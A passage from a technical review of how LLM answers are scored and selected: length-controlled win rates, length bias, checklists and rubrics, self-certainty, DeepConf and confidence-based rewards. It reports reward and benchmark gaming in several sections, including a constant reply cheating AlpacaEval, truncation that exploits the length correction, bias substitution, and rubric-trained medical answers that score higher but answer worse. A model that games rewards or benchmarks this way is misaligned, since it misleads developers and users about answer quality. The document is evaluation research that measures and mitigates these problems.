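The correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. It starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preferences. For query $x$, let $y_m$ be the tested model's answer and $y_b$ the baseline's. The predicted probability that the judge prefers $y_m$ is

$$\text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(y_m)-\text{len}(y_b)}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

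where $\text{logistic}(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in rewards replaced by three terms.

The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and the tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so an extremely long answer gets hardly more credit than a long one. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference when this model is compared with the baseline. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the query for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values allow a model to do relatively better or worse on difficult queries.

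Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulties $\gamma_x$ from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then hold these fixed and fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model does not change the other models' scores.

The second step is to set the length term to zero and average the predictions over the queries:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_{x}\text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \gamma_x(\psi_m-\psi_b)\right)$$

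Suppose a model has a general disadvantage of $-0.5$, a length coefficient of 1, and answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore the query term, the judge prefers this model with probability $\text{logistic}(-0.5 + \tanh(1)) \approx \text{logistic}(0.26)$, or 56%. Without the length term, the probability is $\text{logistic}(-0.5)$, or 38%, so the judge prefers the model more than half the time only because its answers are longer.

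The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. A model gets exactly 50% against itself, and if one model gets 38% against another, the other gets 62% against it.

The correction raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's and Chatbot Arena's rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covered 38 models and had a $p$-value of 0.07, which does not completely rule out chance. Of two simpler corrections, averaging separately over longer and shorter answers reached 0.95, and dividing the win rate by a function of length reached 0.96.

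The correction moved some entries a lot. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places. A Mistral model from Snorkel, entered with best-of-16 selection, fell eight places. Its answers were 28% longer than the baseline's on average.

Correcting for length also creates a new way to cheat. If someone cuts a model's bad answers down to a few characters, the regression can attribute the losses to length and discount them. Doing this to GPT-4's answers gave an ordinary win rate of 3.7 but a corrected one of 25.9. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty that keeps $\phi$ small unless the data strongly support a large value, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2.

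The coefficient $\phi$ also does not separate the effect of padding from that of useful extra content, because both vary with length. In the table, the concise GPT-4 Turbo still scores 41.9 after the correction. Its short answers may have left out things that mattered, or the regression may have removed only part of the judge's bias, but we can't tell from the win rates alone.

The formula also doesn't help choose between answers. Without the length term, its prediction depends only on the model and the query, so two answers from one model to the same query get the same corrected score. To be useful for selection, a correction has to adjust each answer's own score. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* does this for reward models by estimating the average reward of answers of similar length and subtracting it. Across 33 reward models, this improved results on the first RewardBench by an average of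 3.11 points.

### Training on length alone

If length can win a comparison, a model trained to win comparisons may learn mostly to write more. Singhal and colleagues tested this with 7-billion-parameter Llama models. They trained them by reinforcement learning against ordinary reward models, and then repeated the training with a reward that ignored everything except length. For a target length $L$ this reward is

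$$1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

which peaks when the answer has exactly the target length. They also tried selection, sampling eight answers from the original model and returning the longest. The table gives win rates against the original model, so 50 means no gain.

| Data | Learned reward | Length reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WebGPT (web questions) | 58 | 56 | 48 |
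| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| RLCD (dialogues) | 63 | 64 | 52 |

The length reward reproduced nearly all of the gain from preference training. Length also accounted for much of the rise in reward. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the rise remained on WebGPT, 27% on the dialogues, and 53% on Stack Exchange, where the original answers were already near the length limit.

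Even if the judge models that produced the win rates favour longer answers, that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the answers from the model trained with the length reward averaged 118 tokens and did better than the longest-of-eight answers, which averaged 141. The dialogues showed the same pattern. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the usual penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged padding and pushed the trained model towards more descriptive text. Without this penalty, training with the length reward produced win rates of only 53% on WebGPT and 51% on the dialogues.

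These were small models with weak reward models, and later reward models may well depend less on length. Even then, the dependence could be reduced. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack Exchange training pairs so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. The reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the chatbot trained with it wrote shorter answers and beat the normally trained one 57% of the time. The same balancing made the dialogue model worse.

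### The biases that remain

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered a "model" that gave the same uninformative reply to all 805 AlpacaEval instructions. Its length-controlled win rate was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified entry. The length correction made the result worse by raising the win rate from 76.9%, because the reply was short and the regression compensates for shortness. Some tricks did fail, and constant replies containing only self-praise won less than 1% of the time. Controlling for length could not fix the weakness that produced the 86.5%, because that weakness was unrelated to length.

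A constant reply is a deliberate attack. Ordinary training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it against a recent reward model with a penalty for length,

$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tokens}}}{100}$$

and the answers became shorter, as intended. They also became more confident in tone, and the model's accuracy on open factual questions dropped. With $\lambda = 0$, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change. Apparently the training could no longer earn reward through length and turned to another feature that the reward model liked.

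Lamparth and colleagues prove that a standard benchmark with a fixed set of answers can give identical scores whether a correction removes a bias, moves it to another feature or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The difference appears only in the answers a system produces after optimising the corrected reward. They recommend checking those answers, from best-of-N or from training, for changes in confidence and flattery as well as length. None of the 30 published bias corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it.

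### Translation metrics that penalise length

A correction that assumes estimators give long answers higher scores would be wrong for much of translation. In *Penalizing Length* (2025, revised 2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested reference-free metrics on translations between English and 10 other languages and found two separate effects.

In the first experiment, they took English documents with translations that professionals had revised, often rewriting them completely, and treated the translations as error-free. They scored the first segment of each document (a sentence or two), then the first two segments together, and so on up to five. Lengthening a passage only added more correct text, so the score should have stayed the same. Instead, the five-segment passages scored lower on average with every metric they tried, in every language. With MetricX-24, about 80% of individual documents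 scored lower.

The second experiment held the source text fixed. A language model rephrased the translations, and Zhang and colleagues kept a pair of two versions of different lengths only if two professional raters independently judged them equally good. This left 1,759 pairs. An unbiased metric would score the shorter version higher half the time.

| Metric | Fall from one to five segments, out of 100 | Preferred the shorter version |
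|---|---:|---:|
| MetricX-24, reference-free | 4.0–8.0 | 54.2% |
| CometKiwi | 1.5–5.6 | 55.3% |
| AutoMQM with Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5–9.3 | 50.8% |
| AutoMQM with Qwen3-8B | 5.4–13.5 | 49.5% |
| AutoMQM with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8–8.6 | not tested |
| AutoMQM with Gemini 2.5 Flash | not tested | 41.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the longer version, while the two small judges were close to neutral. The learned metrics slightly favoured the shorter version on average, but this varied between languages. For translations from English, MetricX-24 chose the shorter version 63.7% of the time into Arabic but 47.3% into German.

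The fall across segments would cause a cascade with a fixed threshold to send too many long passages for correction. It does not directly affect reranking, where all the candidates translate the same source. The second effect does affect reranking, because length can decide which of two equally good candidates is chosen.

One objection to the first experiment is that longer texts contain more errors. MQM adds up errors without dividing by length, so a metric that predicts MQM scores should give longer texts lower scores. Zhang and colleagues reply that their passages contained no errors, and that the scores fell by far more than an occasional imperfection would explain. A minor error lowers the score by 4 points on the 100-point scale.

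A metric has no guarantee that a text is flawless. If it assigns a 25% chance of a minor error to each segment, its expected penalty grows by one point per segment, so four extra segments add 4 points. The smallest falls for MetricX-24 could therefore be a reasonable allowance for possible errors. A fall of 13.5 points would require about an 84% chance of a minor error in every added segment, which is not credible for translations that professionals had revised. This reply is therefore convincing for the worst judge and weaker for CometKiwi.

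For MetricX-24, Zhang and colleagues traced the length bias to the training data, which contain few long texts without errors. The metric learned to associate length with errors, which is accurate for its training examples but misleading when the translations are better than those examples. Larger versions of MetricX-24 did not reliably show less length bias on the matched pairs, so a lack of capacity probably did not cause it.

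Their fix was to train the metric to predict errors per unit of length,

$$d(x,y) = \frac{\text{error score}(x,y)}{\text{length}}$$

and to multiply the prediction by the length afterwards. A long text with the usual density of errors still gets a larger total penalty, as MQM requires, but length alone no longer signals errors during training. The new version penalised length less on passages of more than three segments, and its agreement with human ratings stayed within 1.5 points of the old version's or improved. Zhang and colleagues present this as a test of the cause, not a finished product.

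### Checking completeness directly

If length matters because a longer answer may cover more, an estimator could check coverage directly. A checklist breaks the query into yes-or-no requirements, and a judge model decides whether the answer meets each one. A rubric is much the same, often with weights or points.

Without such a list, judges easily overlook omissions. In an experiment in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), judges had to pass or fail reports, some of which left out a finding. When the prompt asked only for a verdict and didn't mention completeness, Claude Sonnet passed all of the incomplete reports, Claude Haiku 83.3% and Claude Opus 75.0%. When judges were given a list, its content determined how strict they were. With four automatically written checks, 20.8% of reports passed, and with eight, only 2.1%. A pass in a cascade is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which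 checks the judge applied.

A checklist for the letter asking for the tenant's deposit back might have four requirements. Suppose the chatbot has written two letters, a long one with plenty of background and a short, blunt one.

| Requirement | Weight | Long letter | Short letter |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Asks for the deposit back | 100 | no | yes |
| Explains that the carpet shows ordinary wear | 100 | yes | yes |
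| Sets a date for a reply | 50 | no | yes |
| Offers photographs | 50 | yes | no |

The long letter scores 150 out of 300, or 50%, and the short one scores 250, or 83%. A judge that favors length might have chosen the long letter, even though it never asks for the money.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a way to produce such lists for 130,000 real instructions. Small models first write answers of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then lists the ways an answer could fail, turns them into yes-or-no requirements and gives each a weight. To grade an answer, the larger model scores it on each requirement 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the system averages the scores. If a program can check a requirement exactly, such as whether the text contains a given word, the program's result counts too. The system then compares two answers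 by their weighted averages over all requirements to choose which one to prefer in training.

One instruction was to translate a greeting into Spanish. When asked for an overall score, the judge gave 100 to both a perfect translation and an incoherent string in several languages. With the checklist, it gave the translation 95 and the string 0.

Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these preferences improved it on all five benchmarks. The comparison included Skywork (a leading reward model) and the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a list.

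| Benchmark | Before training | Checklist | Skywork | Judge without a list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 |
| IFEval | 77.3 | 78.6 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 51.0 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 33.4 |

The last column is the most informative comparison because it uses the same judge and removes only the checklist. Adding the checklist turned a decline on every benchmark into a gain. Checklists did better than the Skywork reward model on the three benchmarks that test whether a model follows detailed instructions, but Skywork did better on general chat, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval even after the length correction.

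The paper's title is about training. Specialised reward models were mostly more accurate than checklists at ranking two existing answers on the first RewardBench. The reward model ArmoRM picked the better answer in 97.3% of reasoning pairs and 90.5% of safety pairs, compared with 88.5% and 71.4% for checklists. Checklists beat ArmoRM on a set of difficult chat pairs, by 80.7% to 76.8%, but Skywork, another reward model, reached 89.9%. This evidence favours using a good reward model to select an answer to show a user, unless the query comes with many explicit requirements.

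A checklist is less reliable when the judge makes mistakes on single items. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports that judge models agreed with people on 75% to 86% of individual requirements in a sample of 100 judgments. If a judge is right about each item 85% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four items on the tenant's list right only about half the time.

### When the checks are added up

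A checklist can also bring back the preference for length. Suppose the tenant's list gains five minor requirements worth 30 points each, such as the date the tenancy began and a list of enclosed documents. The long letter meets all five and the short one meets none. The long letter now scores 300 out of 450 points (67%) and the short one 250 (56%), so the long letter wins even though it doesn't ask for the deposit.

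Rubrics used in training also favour completeness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in the collections it analysed, 90.2% of the weight went to requirements that an answer contain something and 8.6% to requirements that it avoid something, such as false statements. During training, the share of "contain" requirements that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" requirements they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and included more incorrect claims, though the analysis does not prove that the rubrics' composition was the cause.

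*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a controlled study of medical advice, provides stronger evidence. Researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on the weighted sum of rubric items, then tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written criteria, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. The model's score on each conversation's own detailed rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on general criteria that training had not touched fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians had agreed on these general criteria, which include whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Two judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%.

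The trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters in response to a prompt stating only that a baby had a fever. The answer failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that it should not bury the referral in verbose text.

The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers and recording the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore earn a higher reward by omitting that recommendation and mentioning one more item.

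When the researchers halved the response limit in training, answers became 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria was still only 27.1. Changing how the items were combined helped more, although length looks like the problem here and newer evaluations on HealthBench do penalise long answers. Their method, ProRubric, puts the items into a few groups and counts a group only if the answer meets every item in it.

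In the tenant's case, the request for the deposit, the explanation and the date could form one group worth 250 points, and the remaining details could form another worth 200. The long letter fails the first group and gets 200 points, or 44%. The short letter gets 250, or 56%, and again scores higher.

With groups, the medical model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and also did better on the detailed rubric, at 35.0. Giving the judge the original list and asking for one overall score worked about as well, at 36.7 and 34.9, so strict grouping may not be essential. In science, though, that simpler approach recovered much less of the loss than the full method did. Summing the items had improved creative and other writing, so there was no loss to recover there.

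Even after training with ProRubric, the medical model scored well below its original 54.1. ProRubric still adds the groups' scores together, so extra material can still earn points, and the model's answers became more than three times as long.

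## Choosing by the model's own confidence: self-certainty

Scoring answers with a checklist requires a judge model to read every answer. The model that wrote the answer has already computed a probability for each token in it, so a score based on those probabilities requires no training and very little extra compute.

Earlier methods asked the model about its answer. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being right. Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage is cruder, but it works even when a provider hides the model's probabilities. Hsu and colleagues used this method in two forms. The model either writes its confidence along with its answer or rates the answer in a second call, which costs more but also allows one model to rate another's answer.

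In experiments by Taubenfeld and colleagues, P(True) ranked answers to the same query better than stated confidence did, but it needs an extra call for every candidate. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) argue in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* that these extra calls make such methods hard to use with many samples, and they propose self-certainty, which needs no further prompt.

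### Reading the word probabilities

At each position, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. The average log-likelihood uses only the probabilities of the picked tokens. It is the logarithm of the response probability that Taubenfeld and colleagues used, so both measures rank answers in the same order. Entropy is computed from the whole distribution and equals $-\sum_j p_{ij}\log p_{ij}$ at position $i$, where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ at that position. Low entropy means the model is fairly confident about the next token.

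Self-certainty also uses the whole distribution, and measures how far it is from giving every token the same probability. For an answer of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log(V\,p_{ij})\right]$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words. If the model gives each a probability of 0.5, both logarithms are $\log 1$ and self-certainty is 0. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is $-\frac{1}{2}(\log 1.8 + \log 0.2)$, or about 0.51. Self-certainty at that position stays 0.51 even if the model picks the unlikely word, while the log-likelihood would drop from −0.11 to −2.30. An unusual but harmless choice of word therefore lowers an answer's score less under self-certainty than under log-likelihood.

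The formula gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so the score can change even when the probability of the most likely token stays the same. With three tokens, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give a self-certainty of 0.93, but 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 give 1.27. Real vocabularies often have more than 100,000 tokens, so the score depends mostly on how low the probabilities are for tokens the model would almost never use.

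Self-certainty still works better than the alternatives. Kang and colleagues sampled up to 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of recent maths problems. Self-certainty was the only measure whose choices kept improving up to 64 samples, while the others levelled off or got worse after 16. The other measures' scores rose with the length of the answer, but self-certainty hardly did. Log-likelihood also favoured outputs that never reached an answer, often because the model had started repeating itself.

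The comparison with majority voting is less flattering. These are averages over three maths benchmarks and one in which the model predicts what a program will output:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| First usable answer | 47.94 |
| Highest self-certainty | 52.71 |
| Majority vote | 56.15 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 56.51 |

In the weighted vote, the system ranks the $N$ answers by self-certainty and gives the answer at rank $r$

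$$(N - r + 1)^p$$

votes. With $p = 0$ this is an ordinary majority vote, and with a very large $p$ the top-ranked answer decides alone. The result in the table is for $p = 1.2$, the best of the four values tried, and it beats the plain vote by only 0.36 points. With $p = 2$, the weighted vote did worse than the plain one.

Another way to combine the two signals is to average the self-certainty of all samples that reach the same final answer, then pick the answer with the highest average. With this method, one wrong sample with high self-certainty can outrank dozens of correct ones. On the MATH benchmark, its accuracy fell from 46.9% with eight samples to 32.9% with 64, while the accuracy of majority voting rose from 58.6% to 63.4%.

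*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) reports similar results with newer models and harder problems, many of them from 2026 competitions. With up to eight samples, self-certainty alone scored 25.4% for Qwen3-1.7B and 33.8% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 25.9% and 33.9% for majority voting. The rank-weighted vote reached 26.3% and 34.7%.

Self-certainty is more useful where voting is impossible, as with code, because two correct programs rarely match word for word. Kang and colleagues also tested it on code generation, where it beat greedy decoding with both models, and the gain grew with the number of samples. It could score the tenant's letters too, but they did not test it on anything like a letter.

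### DeepConf and the weakest stretch

An average over a long solution can hide a bad patch in the middle. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, noticed that confidence often dropped sharply around phrases such as "wait" and "think again", and that errors tended to follow. Their method, DeepConf, looks for these drops. It scores each position by the $k$ most probable tokens only,

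$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_{ij}$$

which is high when one token is likely and the runners-up are not. It then averages $C_i$ over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens. A solution's overall score can be its lowest window, the average of its lowest 10% of windows, or its "tail confidence", the average over the last 2,048 tokens.

For each problem, the system samples 512 solutions, keeps the most confident 10% or 90%, and takes a vote among them, weighted by confidence. The table shows some results with tail confidence. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions.

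| Model and benchmark | Majority vote | Top 10% vote | Top 90% vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 83.9 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA Diamond | 72.5 | 74.0 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3 | 89.4 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 62.9 | 63.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 99.9 | 97.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 92.9 |

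Across all 14 combinations of model and benchmark that Fu and colleagues list, keeping only the most confident 10% of solutions gained an average of 2.3 points over majority voting. It helped in 11 combinations and hurt in three. Keeping 90% gained 0.4 points on average. The improvement comes from dropping solutions, since weighting the votes by average confidence without dropping any never gained more than 0.4 points.

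A competition has only about 30 problems, so the 4-point loss for GPT-OSS-120B is roughly one problem and the 14-point gain for DeepSeek-8B is roughly four. Fu and colleagues repeated each test 64 times, but on the same problems, so the sample of problems is still small. They attribute the losses to problems where the model was confident in a wrong answer. On those problems, the filter discards the less confident solutions, including some with the right answer.

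DeepConf can also save compute by stopping low-confidence solutions early. It first writes 16 complete solutions to set a cutoff, then stops any new solution as soon as the confidence in one window falls below that cutoff. It stops sampling altogether once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B used 84.7% fewer tokens this way and reached 97.9% accuracy, compared with 97.1% for the full majority vote. Some of the saving comes from the 95% rule, which would also shorten an ordinary vote.

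### Fluency or logic?

A model can assign high probability to each next word while building on an earlier mistake. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that accounts for this by carrying uncertainty forward from earlier steps. Self-certainty and DeepConf do not do this explicitly, which leaves open how much their scores depend on the reasoning at all.

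Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested this by damaging the reasoning before scoring it. They sampled 10 answers per question from each of three small models, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and logic. They computed self-certainty, log-likelihood and entropy under several conditions. In one, the scoring model scored each step without seeing the earlier ones. In another, they shuffled the sentences. In a third, they computed the scores with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is much too small to follow most of the arguments.

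Kim and Kim report that the damage made selection worse by less than 1 point on average. The loss should have been much larger if the scores depended on logic, so they conclude that the scores mostly track fluency and familiar answer formats.

Their tables show larger losses, but they are inconsistent. In the main table for the small scorer, Qwen3-8B falls from 52.02% to 32.83% on GPQA Diamond with self-certainty. But the main tables also give Qwen3-8B 36.39% on GSM8K's school arithmetic, while the detailed results in the appendix give it about 96%. The appendix is far more believable, since the same model gets over 95% on the harder MATH problems. In the appendix, self-certainty lowers the GPQA Diamond score only from 61.11% to 58.59%.

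Averaging the detailed results for self-certainty over all models and benchmarks gives an accuracy of 58.6% with intact reasoning, 57.3% with shuffled sentences and 56.2% with the small scorer. These losses are small relative to total accuracy but large relative to the few points that selection adds. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, the small scorer lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 86.1%. Kang and colleagues measured 82.1% for unselected answers from that model, under somewhat different settings, so the small scorer may have lost nearly half of the benefit of selection. The tables therefore support the conclusion that much, but not all, of the scores' usefulness survives when the logic is gone, which is a weaker conclusion than the text draws.

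Kim and Kim also proposed a score meant to improve on self-certainty. It computes self-certainty twice, once normally and once with the question and earlier steps hidden, and subtracts half of the second value from the first. This should remove some of the effect of fluency and leave the part that depends on logic. Kim and Kim write that the new score improved selection, but in their table it scored below ordinary self-certainty on all five benchmarks. If fluency were just noise, removing some of it should have helped. A model may write more fluently when it knows how to solve a problem, which would make fluency a reasonable clue to whether its answer is right.

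Other evidence suggests that whether confidence indicates sound reasoning depends on the model. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini the correct answers and had it grade the reasoning in solutions by nine models. When they narrowed the selection from the most confident half of the solutions to the most confident tenth, the average grade rose from 85.7 to 88.5 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but fell from 81.5 to 69.7 for Phi-4-Reasoning. Phi's most confident solutions were still right slightly more often than DeepSeek's (79.3% compared with 77.1%), so its confidence was a good sign of a correct answer but not of sound reasoning.

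Gwak and Ritter held correctness fixed by comparing only solutions that reached the right answer. A judge model that wasn't told how the solutions had been chosen preferred the one with the highest self-certainty more often than it preferred a random one. The difference was 13.2 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 11.7 for Qwen3-4B. More than half of the comparisons were ties, and fluency may also affect a judge model's choices.

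### Confidence as a training reward

Intuitor, a method from 2025, trains a model with its own average self-certainty as the only reward, so it doesn't need correct answers to be supplied. It uses GRPO, which here reinforces answers with above-average self-certainty for that question.

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (October 2026), Lu, Yang and colleagues tracked three small models through this kind of training. All three improved at first and then got worse. In a clear case of overoptimisation, Qwen3-1.7B's average self-certainty rose from 55.03 at step 30 to 61.54 at step 80, while its accuracy on held-out maths problems fell from 73.43% to zero. In another comparison in the same paper, accuracy under Intuitor fell less, from 69.7% to 62.7%.

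One of the failures shows that a wrong answer can have high self-certainty. In a task involving the divisors of 284, the overtrained model listed and rechecked them repeatedly but left out 142, even though it had computed 284/2 = 142 earlier in the same answer. The self-certainty of its answer was 101.60, compared with 93.74 for the answer from its best stage of training. Repeatedly checking the same list produces predictable text, which gets a high self-certainty score.

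At its best point, before the decline, Intuitor had raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 12 benchmarks from 24.0% to 34.5%, close to the 36.1% that ordinary training with correct answers achieved. But Lu and colleagues found that point using a validation set with known answers, so a developer without reference answers would not know when to stop training.

Their fix makes the reward harder to earn, so that a few extremely certain passages are not enough. It sorts the tokens of an answer from most to least certain, takes ten windows along that ranking, and compares them with the same windows of another answer to the question. An answer has to score higher in at least eight of the ten windows to beat the other answer, and it has to beat three-quarters of the other answers to earn any reward. Training ignores any question on which all the answers get the same reward.

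With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished training at 39.2%, higher than the model trained with correct answers, and Qwen3-1.7B finished at 45.3%, compared with Intuitor's best score of 43.5%. Llama-3.2-3B reached 26.2% with this method and 27.1% when rewarded for agreeing with the majority answer.

Gwak and Ritter gave self-certainty a much smaller role in the reward. They mainly rewarded answers for agreeing with the majority. Self-certainty could add or subtract at most 0.05 among the answers that agreed, so it could never make a minority answer worth more than a majority one. With training on 30 competition problems, this adjustment raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on four benchmarks from 25.5% to 27.5% but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 39.6% to 37.8%.

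### Confidence in agent tasks

An agent such as a customer-service bot alternates between writing and acting. It looks up a booking, reads the result, answers the customer and perhaps issues a refund. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares different scores for picking one of eight attempts at tasks like this, using two models. The table gives average success rates over four benchmarks.

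| Method of choosing | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of the eight attempts | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| Highest self-certainty | 29.0 | 51.5 |
| DeepConf, tail | 31.4 | 53.2 |
| DeepConf, lowest 10% | 27.4 | 55.8 |
| Progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| Perfect choice | 45.4 | 67.5 |

Picking the attempt with the highest self-certainty was worse than picking one at random. A related test measured how well the score predicted whether an attempt would succeed. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, self-certainty had an AUROC between 0.37 and 0.40 for three of the four models, so failed attempts usually got higher scores than successful ones. On the airline tasks, the AUROC reached 0.84 for one of those three models. The airline set has only 50 tasks, but a score that is good in one domain and misleading in another is hard to use.

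One likely cause is that the exact text of a command to a tool is rarer than ordinary prose. In an example that Oh and colleagues examined, the model gave low probabilities to tool calls that were correct. Their own score, progress advantage, corrects for this by comparing the trained model $\pi$ with the version before reinforcement learning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

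Here $a$ is the next token and $s$ is everything before it. If a token is rare in general, both models give it a low probability, and this cancels out in the ratio. The ratio therefore measures how much more probable the token is under the trained model. In theory, if training has fully optimised the model, this ratio equals, up to a constant factor, the token's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the model's average choice at that point.

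Nobody knows whether a released model meets that condition, and outsiders often lack the right earlier version to compare it with. Oh and colleagues also picked the best way of combining token scores for each task, which inflates the results in the table. They report, however, that a single fixed way still beat the other methods. Subtracting a second model's probabilities worked much better for Oh and colleagues than hiding the earlier steps did for Kim and Kim.

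An outside judge sometimes predicted success much better than any of these scores. On the retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge had an AUROC of at least 0.85 for three of the four models, while progress advantage scored between 0.66 and 0.72. On the airline tasks, progress advantage predicted success better than the judge for three of the four models.

### Judges that share the answerer's mistakes

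A developer can prompt the model that wrote an answer to grade it, but such a judge tends to favour its own output. To avoid this bias, Hsu and colleagues used Google's Gemini to grade the answers that Llama 3.2 wrote in their experiments. The bias may have the same source as a confidence score, namely the probabilities the model assigns to words. The model chose its words because it assigned them high probability, and it will assign them just as high a probability when it reads them as a judge.

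This favouritism does little damage when all the candidates come from one model, since each gets the same advantage. It matters when the candidates come from several models and one of them is also the judge, and in a cascade, where a cheap model that checks its own work may accept answers it should have passed to a stronger model. The model's factual errors are a problem in every case, because the false information that led to a wrong answer is still in the model when it grades that answer.

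Hsu and colleagues compared self-grading with trained confidence scores on long answers. Llama 3.2 wrote answers for 11 datasets, including summaries, code and medical advice. Both methods predicted the grade, from 0 to 1, that each answer would get from a metric with access to a reference. In the first, Llama predicted the grade directly after seeing up to 16 graded examples. In the second, a small regression model was trained to convert a single confidence signal into a grade, using either Llama's stated confidence or the agreement among three samples.

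The typical error (root mean square) was 0.14 to 0.16 for the trained confidence scores and 0.22 to 0.23 for Llama as a judge. With only 16 training examples, the best confidence signal still had an error of 0.17. Both methods relied on the same model, so this doesn't show that confidence beats an outside judge.

Part of the gap also arises because the fluency grades for summaries hardly varied. The regression could get within 0.02 by always predicting something close to the usual grade, while the judge was off by more than 0.3. On a separate set of answers with human ratings, the regression again had the lower error, 0.26 compared with at least 0.32. But GPT-4 wrote those answers, so Llama's "confidence" was about another model's work. The benefit seems to come from learning how to convert the signal into a grade rather than from any special knowledge a model has of itself.

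Agreement among the samples was the best signal in these tests, but it gives all three answers to a question the same score, so it can't choose among them.

### Reading a judge's probabilities

A judge model's token probabilities contain more information than the grade it prints. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* starts from two problems with printed grades. They change when the judge grades the same answer again, and they bunch near the top of the scale, which produces ties. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge had the second problem.

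One remedy is to average the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\sum_k k\,P(k)$$

Suppose a judge gives one of the tenant's letters an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4, and gives another letter an 8 with probability 0.9 and a 7 with probability 0.1. The most likely grade is 8 for both, but the weighted grades are 8.4 and 7.9.

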